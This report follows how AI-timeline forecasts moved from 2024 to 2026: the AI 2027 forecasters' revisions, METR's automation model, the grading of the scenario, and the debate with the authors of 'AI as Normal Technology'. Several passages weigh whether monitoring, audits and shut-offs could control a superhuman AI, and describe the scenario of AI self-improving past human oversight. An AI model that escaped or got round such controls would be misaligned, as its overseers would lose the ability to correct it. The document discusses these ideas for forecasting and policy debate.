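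The new model's predictions about what happens after the automated coder are less certain. In the old model, each doubling of AI's research speed took about 70% as long as the one before, so progress exploded. In the new model's median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. Progress can still accelerate because computing power keeps growing, and in 38% of simulations improvements in taste are enough by themselves to accelerate it.

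### Eight parameters instead of 33

Thomas Kwa of METR had written a summary of the AI Futures Model and found it very complex. It has 33 parameters, and the one that sets how much easier each doubling gets can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049 by itself. Kwa thought time horizons too poorly defined to pin that number down. The alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons at all. Its core is two equations:

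S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log CS − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As f grows, people concentrate on the tasks that are left. With half the tasks automated, each remaining task gets twice as much human effort, and with 99% automated it gets a hundred times as much. This extra effort improves the software, which raises f again through the second equation. In that equation, σ is the S-shaped curve METR uses for its horizons, and E is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the work. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to people and computing power, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, and v sets how quickly better AI leads to more automation.

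Kwa made three modelling choices that should make the forecast later. Nothing in the model is superexponential unless its inputs are, AI never fully automates research, and extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human work on the rest. The median date for 99% automation is still 2032. That date is most sensitive to β and v, and METR reports that both would have to be unfavourable to push it past 2036. Kwa suspects any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

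The result weakens titotal's main objection, because it gives a date in the early 2030s without using the curve he attacked. It isn't independent confirmation, since Kwa based the model on the project's own model. The new model also relies on a guess about automation instead of one about time horizons. Kwa assumed that AI was already doing between a quarter and a half of AI research tasks in January 2026, and that software was becoming five times as efficient each year. In the same month as Kwa's note, METR's own trial of AI's effect on developers produced only weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. Kwa couldn't test the model on earlier years either, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. The model also assumes that computing power and software keep improving, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the wall is.

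## Have forecasters' timelines moved since 2024, and did critics move them?

Kokotajlo and Lifland adjust their models' dates for what they think the models leave out, and publish the results as their own medians. During 2025 both moved their medians to dates years later. By November 2026 they expected AI to take over AI research in 2027.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their forecasts up to January 2026, and the project's updates give the later ones. The forecasts cover four milestones. "Top-expert AI" can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The superhuman coder comes from the original timelines model. The automated coder comes from that model's successor and could replace a company's whole coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher can do all that coding and also judge what to try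 next as well as a top research team can.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Top-expert AI | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | Top-expert AI | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | Top-expert AI | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | Top-expert AI | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Top-expert AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
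| July to August 2025 | Top-expert AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Top-expert AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Top-expert AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Top-expert AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

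(The April 2026 dates for top-expert AI come from subtracting the year and a half by which the project said they had moved.)

The rows aren't perfectly comparable even within one milestone. Kokotajlo's April 2025 figure, for example, comes from a statement about the "intelligence explosion". In August 2026, AI Futures Project also decided that its forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The project acknowledges that its forecasters hadn't agreed on this before, so some of the later shift could come from the new definition.

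### The move to later dates

Lifland's two-year move in July 2025 is the clearest case of critics changing a forecaster's median. He attributes it to corrections to the timelines model and to "downlift", METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers. The project credits Peter Johnson and titotal with most of the corrections, so that part of the move meets the test of causation set out at the start. The developer trial was new evidence, and Lifland doesn't say how much of the two-year move was due to it. He next moved his median to 2035, after early results from the AI Futures Model, which included some of the same critics' corrections along with a lot of the project's own work.

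Kokotajlo did not credit any outside critic when he explained his changes in timeline. In February 2025 he moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because his colleagues Lifland and Jurkovic had convinced him that there were large gaps between benchmarks and real work. He suspected that their argument convinced him because of a recent slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. In August he mentioned a good conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the reviewers of Epoch's GATE model, but didn't say that it had changed his number. By November he was saying that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". The essay in Asterisk attributed everyone's shift partly to the improved model, so critics may have influenced him indirectly.

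News outlets reported the later dates when the new model came out. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project complained that several of these stories implied it had once been confident about 2027. They also compared its old *most likely* year with the new model's result at median settings, which made the delay look longer than it was, and mistook the default date on the model's website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. The two men's medians for top-expert AI were four years apart at the time.

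These complaints are fair, but the project had made the mistakes easy to make. It conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. Also, 2027 had not always been just the most likely year. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing it.

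### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 contained many dated predictions, which gave AI Futures Project another way to check its timelines. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress" score, which is 1 if reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. For instance, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario had a company like it reaching $500 billion in June, and OpenAI had reached that value by October. A rise that took six months instead of two would score about a third.

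Seven of these 15 predictions concerned computing power. To stop those seven from dominating, the authors averaged within each category before combining the categories. This put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, which they reported as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a more flattering result, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Individual results varied widely. AI 2027 had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the standard set of coding problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly beat the prediction of $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve the project had published. The authors judged most of the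 qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they had imagined rival companies three to nine months behind the leader and now thought the gap was two months at most.

The weakest result was for AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which drives the whole scenario. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that this effect was at only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The AI Futures Project replied that the grade was arguably too harsh. It said that METR's developer trial had led the authors to lower their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the scenario had started from too high a level, and that there had been real progress since. That reasonably explains the low score, but the newsletter is right that an average can hide a failure in the part that matters most.

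The authors used the grade to adjust the scenario's dates. AI 2027 puts the start of its intelligence explosion at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months becomes 32, which moves the start to the end of 2027. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to mid-2028. In July Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the post raising their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and in August the project put it at 70 to 90%. In the August review, the authors also noted that the state-controlled merger of China's AI projects, which the scenario had imagined for mid-2026, had not happened. They doubted that the leading companies' security had reached the level they had predicted.

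### The model that overtook two forecasts

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted AI's time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of software task it could complete half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, had a time horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because growth might recently have sped up, Cotra raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

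Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, and METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours. In early March Cotra, by then working at METR, wrote that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". Because the 12-hour figure was very uncertain, she gave more weight to the 19 tasks in METR's suite that would take a person over eight hours. The model had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though they had unusually precise instructions. She no longer thought it very plausible that after ten more months of progress AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

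Her new guess was over 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it. She also doubted that "time horizon" would mean much at that length, because a project lasting months is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, which makes it easier to divide among several people than debugging one fault. If AI managers could divide such projects well enough, agents that reliably handled 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

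Critics played no part in this revision, which Cotra attributes entirely to what the new model and other agents had done. The revision may have been too large. METR's highest figure for a public model in November was 27 hours, much closer to the 24 hours she had abandoned than to the 100 in her March post. But METR had changed its tasks by then, and the AI companies had stronger models they hadn't released, so the comparison doesn't show which forecast was better.

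In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project attributed the changes mostly to measured progress. It had switched to METR's enlarged task suite, added new models and shortened its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. Critics had complained that METR's old suite was too small, and the larger one showed a faster trend, so any influence they had here brought the dates closer.

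### The updates of August and November 2026

In August the project's medians moved only slightly earlier, but its method changed considerably. It now estimated the automated coder's arrival in three ways, using METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the third method assumed that *u* − 1, where *u* is the speed-up, doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that *u* was then 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to *u* = 20. For *u* − 1 to rise from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the coder would arrive in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would arrive in late 2027.

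The project said it made the change partly because people disagreed strongly about whether time horizons grow superexponentially, and the answer could shift the forecast greatly. This was titotal's main criticism. But the project doesn't credit titotal for the change, and Kokotajlo had already said in December that he would rather extrapolate programmers' speed-up if better data existed. By the test used here, the change of method doesn't count as a response to critics.

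All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

Three months later the project published AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, with the subtitle "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The main cause was a METR report on research inside Anthropic. According to ifeng's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's internal models had been rising between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast since late 2025 as before. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the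 extra speed came from AI's own help with research, and stressed that this was very uncertain. (The article's title begins "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", so Kokotajlo made headlines for moving in this direction as well.)

The AI Futures Project took 1.9 as its estimate of the overall acceleration. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone had sped up progress to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times its past rate. AI 2027 had implied that AI would reach this speedup around April 2027, so on this measure actual progress was five months ahead of the scenario. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives a speedup of less than 1.1.

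To get a date, the project kept only the runs of its simulation in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In these runs, the median for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model, since even the most aggressive of the project's August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The project tried to work out why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

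The corrections made in 2025, including the fix for the bug titotal had exposed, may be part of the answer. They lowered the model's estimate of how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. If METR's guess is right, AI's help grew much faster in 2026 than the corrected model predicted. Titotal was right about the code, but fixing it would then have made the forecast for late 2026 less accurate.

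### Responsive or unstable?

There is a good case that these revisions show forecasters doing their job. They published dates and reasons, moved their timelines in both directions, and graded themselves by a method that made them look worse. A forecaster whose median had stayed the same throughout would deserve less trust. Others also had trouble keeping up with AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd admitted to the same mistake, having argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030.

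The pattern of the revisions is less reassuring. If forecasters use all the evidence they have, nobody should be able to predict whether their next revision will be earlier or later. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row from February 2025 to January 2026, then earlier in each update during the rest of 2026. Such runs suggest that he gave each piece of news too little weight, although they can also happen by chance. The reversals suggest giving news too much weight. In August 2026 Lifland wrote that 2030, his original median for a superhuman coder, now looked more accurate than the old model's December 2028. By November he expected that an AI able to do much more than code would arrive in 2027.

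In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction, but months late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal progress all along. He also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, withdrew an earlier endorsement of METR's findings. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would naturally give them more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli also doubted Anthropic's internal polls, in which staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. In the model Tadepalli used, making everyone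 even seven times as fast is worth about as much as having 49 (7²) times as many people, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question about its newest models, the median answer equated losing them with losing 40% of headcount, which corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 times.

OpenAI's answers don't show what happened at Anthropic, but a range from 1.3 to 12 is far too wide to support a date within a few months. Outsiders can't narrow the range much. METR wrote that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report most of the evidence that was most useful for judging the main conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up their research.

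Tadepalli's first objection applies even if METR is right. METR's report concerns how fast AI is taking over AI research, and people with long timelines often accept that this will happen. They doubt that an AI that can do AI research could quickly become expert in every other field, because other fields need data that nobody can collect quickly. The report has no evidence on that point. The project's forecasters gave top-expert AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so some of their medians for it now fell by that date too.

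The medians are therefore a poor basis for any decision that depends on the exact year. Lifland's date for top-expert AI moved four years later between April and November 2025, then about a year and a half earlier by April 2026. The probabilities are more useful. In April 2025 the original model implied a substantial chance of drastic change by the end of 2027, and the forecasters kept that chance above zero even when their medians were in the 2030s. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case progress is slower.

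## What came of the exchange between AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"?

Most critics of AI 2027's dates dispute how fast AI will improve. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor think it matters more how quickly people can put AI to use. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay making this case, *AI as Normal Technology*, two weeks after AI 2027 came out, though the timing was a coincidence. Many readers saw the two essays as opposite extremes, and the two teams spent much of 2025 answering each other.

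### Why AI's effects might be slow

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Researchers invent new methods, such as large language models. Companies then turn the methods into products, and people and firms decide whether to use them. Finally, industries reorganise around the products, which may require new laws and habits. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster research need not speed up the later stages.

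AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also used a feedback loop, in which better cars collected better data, which improved the cars further, but it took them over two decades because every round had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many slow loops of this kind. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even from each employer.

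Unreliable products slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis. Even a reliable technology may do little until people change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around production lines, and its benefits hardly appeared in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. AI may be following a similar course. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

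Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable AI from gaining power over the world around it. Engineers already limit dangerous systems with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. None of these methods depends on alignment, which means getting an AI to act as its developers and users intend. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways.

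In AI 2027, AI takes over AI research, improves itself until it is superintelligent, and then overcomes the practical obstacles that slow everyone else down. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the last step most firmly. They argue that the obstacles are in hospitals, courts and factories, so improving the AI's design doesn't remove them. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent because people can use AI too, and they doubt that AI alone could far outperform trained people with AI tools at most real work. They also deny that safety depends mainly on alignment.

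"AI as Normal Technology" allows that AI methods could improve very fast. It expects AI research to be automated gradually, but says its argument about the economy doesn't depend on this. A shorter doubling time on METR's graph is therefore not evidence against the paper's view, which also makes that view hard to test. The paper does predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It gives no date for either prediction and doesn't say how big a lead would count as meaningful.

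### The forecasters' reply

Scott Alexander replied that summer in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training sessions before it can install a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open a chatbot without asking anyone. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

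Alexander's better argument was that AI 2027 doesn't depend on hospitals adopting AI quickly. The most important users in the scenario are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. An AI company faces little regulation, is good at using AI and already uses its own models. If AI can improve itself inside such a company, slow adoption elsewhere won't prevent it from becoming superintelligent. Alexander called this recursive self-improvement the key disagreement and noted that "AI as Normal Technology" had treated it as a side issue. His argument works only if AI research can continue without much help from the slow outside world, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

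Alexander also questioned the speed limits. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have needed two decades because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and that efficiency could improve. He agreed that audits and monitoring are useful while AI is close to human level, but not against a much smarter AI. He noted that intelligence agencies have good computer security and still have to worry about whether their own staff are spies.

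He complained that Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't commit to a date. They had compared the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when nobody could have foreseen electricity, so he guessed that they expected 50 to 100 years to pass before anything more drastic happened. But he agreed with many of their policy proposals and called them "maybe 75% allies".

### Is there a middle ground?

In September, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They declined to answer Alexander point by point because they thought he "mostly talks past us". He had made recursive self-improvement the centre of the dispute, but they thought it would not lead to superintelligence because the bottlenecks are outside the AI. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved recursive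 self-improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disputed Alexander's picture of adoption. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The 12% and Alexander's 76% come from different surveys about different uses, so both could be right. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good point about how intensively people use AI, because nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day.

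The guide argues that a middle ground between the two essays is hard to find. Each gives a different causal account of how AI affects society, so combining parts of both may lead to contradictions. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that if they were wrong, they would probably be wrong about everything.

But the guide also says that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one without the other. For example, a May 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology reports that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers justify extraordinary government action. It is much harder to combine the forecasters' belief that self-improving AI would overcome outside obstacles with Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that it couldn't.

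Narayanan and Kapoor did change their minds about one thing in the guide. They had dismissed the feeling that people were adopting AI unusually fast as a cognitive bias, and now wrote, "We now realize that we were wrong." Companies can release a new ability to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this had probably made adoption slightly faster, though it felt dramatically faster. It was a small concession, and they didn't credit the forecasters for it. (They also mention that Kokotajlo, in a podcast with one of them, had admitted that his 2021 predictions about AI's social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.)

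### The joint essay

The two sides published a joint essay in Asterisk in November 2025. It grew out of a July workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, which Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini attended. The participants spent two days looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft from conversations with the others, who revised it until it represented their views. The essay therefore records agreement that already existed, and nobody in it reports having been persuaded.

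Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI". Both sides use it to mean AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, only faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, with industries adopting it gradually and people moving to other tasks as AI takes over some. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. Both sides could accept these statements because their disagreement is over whether it will arrive. The forecasters added a footnote saying that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

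Both sides also agreed that AI might soon beat human experts on most existing benchmarks and still fail at simple chores, such as booking a flight to Paris. They thought AI would matter at least as much as the internet. On policy, they wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and more research on alignment, which they considered unsolved. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, and agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. They had already agreed on most of these policies before the exchange. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended transparency rules and whistleblower protections in April, and Alexander had listed both among the points he shared with them.

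The essay left the larger disputes open. The forecasters thought some benchmarks, including METR's, were important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought a high score showed little about whether AI could do the job. The forecasters thought AI would plausibly stop failing at simple chores within five years and probably within ten, but their critics expected this to take much longer. The forecasters also thought that, without alignment, other methods of control would fail against superhuman AI.

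Narayanan and Kapoor did give the kind of number Alexander had wanted. They expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

### Which statements can be checked?

Several of the shared statements have dates, or apply until strong AGI arrives.

| Statement in the joint essay | Applies to | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could beat experts on all the benchmarks in the main 2025 model reports | 2027 or 2028 | On course where METR has tested it |
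| AI won't be able to work autonomously for long periods | Until strong AGI | Wrong for some kinds of task |
| Automating part of AI research won't speed up the whole dramatically | Until strong AGI | Disputed |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive | Before 2029 | Not due, but no longer common ground |
| AI won't be able to discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Depends on the definition |
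| AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably | End of 2029 | Not due |

The first and last rows are only claims that something could happen, so almost nothing could prove them wrong. The benchmark statement, which covered METR's RE-Bench, still looks well judged after METR's November 2026 results on coding and optimisation.

By Kapoor and Narayanan's own account, the statement about autonomy failed within six months. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They pointed out that the "single prompt" was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the agents' logs. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task with little or no human help.

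Whether AI has "dramatically" sped up AI research depends on which estimate one accepts. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration runs from a factor of 1.1, which would fit the joint essay, to 2.9, which arguably wouldn't. The essay's statement about science is also vague, since it doesn't specify whether a mathematical proof counts as science or how much human direction an "independent" discovery allows.

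The agreement about strong AGI lasted about a year. When the essay came out, the forecasters' medians ranged from 2030 to 2035, so they could agree, "though only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave top-expert AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. At least some of them now think the shared statement is more likely wrong than right. The two sides had agreed about the next few years partly because the forecasters' timelines were unusually long that autumn.

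### What each side did next

The joint essay ended by promising that the two teams would develop metrics together to show which future was coming. They do not appear to have jointly published any such metrics by December 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor instead helped launch CRUX, which tests AI on long, realistic tasks. They introduced it in April in AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. Princeton's *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities* (2026) lists 17 authors for the project's first paper. None of them wrote AI 2027, but one, Steve Newman, works at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, which had tried to find the cruxes of the disagreement between the two camps.

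The project has since tested the forecasters' central premise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) named Kokotajlo's team among those whose forecasts rely on AI doing AI research. Kirgis and Kapoor's team gave the main question from each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

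They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without human help and proposed directions much like those the original authors took. But they soon abandoned these directions based on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing course. The agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

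Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. More capable models have also come out since. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that their well-known views could have influenced the study, and say they want people who disagree with them on the core team in future.

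The result is consistent with the AI Futures Model, in which research taste is the next skill AI needs after automated coding. It also shows that AI still had poor research taste in the summer of 2026.

Kapoor and Narayanan think this could matter a great deal because of Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If AI does a share *s* of the work 100 times as fast and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole goes faster by a factor of

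1 / ((1 − s) + s/100)

If AI speeds up half the work, overall progress is just under 2 times as fast, and if it speeds up 80%, progress is 4.8 times as fast. The AI Futures Project's estimate for November 2026, that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, would require speeding up only about two fifths of the work. Both sides would therefore expect a speed-up of that size at this stage. They disagree about whether the share of work that AI does not speed up will soon shrink to almost nothing.

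Narayanan and Kapoor now pay much more attention to recursive self-improvement. In the September 2025 guide, they said their framework would hold even if AI improved itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a major machine-learning conference the following July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. This is the clearest change of position on either side, although the guide's footnote had already suggested this shift. Narayanan still thought that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

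In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation, STABL. The first question on its agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the original essay covered in a few sentences. They still hold that human and organisational change will limit the pace, and say they take self-improvement seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most forecasts. They don't credit AI 2027 for the new emphasis. In his talk, Narayanan mentions how rapidly AI was advancing in software engineering and AI research, so those advances may have influenced them more than Alexander's arguments did.

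The forecasters show fewer signs of having changed their views. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added figures for revenue and programmer speed-up to its timelines. Both measure AI in use, as Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended, but the project doesn't credit them. It now assumes that no government will slow AI development, which removes one of the institutional brakes from its forecasts. Alexander may be an exception. A reader commenting on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, refers to "his diffusion gap", apparently a delay between AI being able to do most office work and employers using it to do so. But he had already accepted in his 2025 reply that some users would lag behind.

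On policy, the two sides still agree mainly about testing and disclosure. In August the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for American regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter had argued in May against restricting what AI companies can release, because this burdens companies for harms that other people might cause. It called instead for stronger defences across society, and was more favourable to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

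## Do adversarial collaborations and public debates change anyone's mind?

The joint essay in Asterisk recorded what the two camps already agreed on, and nobody measured their views before and after they talked. The Forecasting Research Institute has made such measurements twice, both times asking how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe this century. It brought together people who disagreed and gave them weeks or months to argue, but neither side changed the other's forecasts much.

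### The 2022 tournament

The institute put 172 questions to 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. They began by forecasting alone and later worked in teams, which eventually mixed the two groups. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process designed to reward people for accurate predictions and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. However, the institute couldn't directly reward accuracy on the largest questions, because nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay for it.

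The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every extinction risk in the tournament, and the gap was widest for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had "materially moved" the other.

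The two groups were often much closer on short-run questions. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but it happened in 2025.

By then 38 of the questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

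| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, by a factor of two to four on each. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the questions were independent. But all four depended largely on whether language models would improve faster than expected, so together they provide little more evidence than one question would.

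The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. Superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and climate experts 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

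The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero. This is weak evidence either way, since only a few of the short-run questions were about AI.

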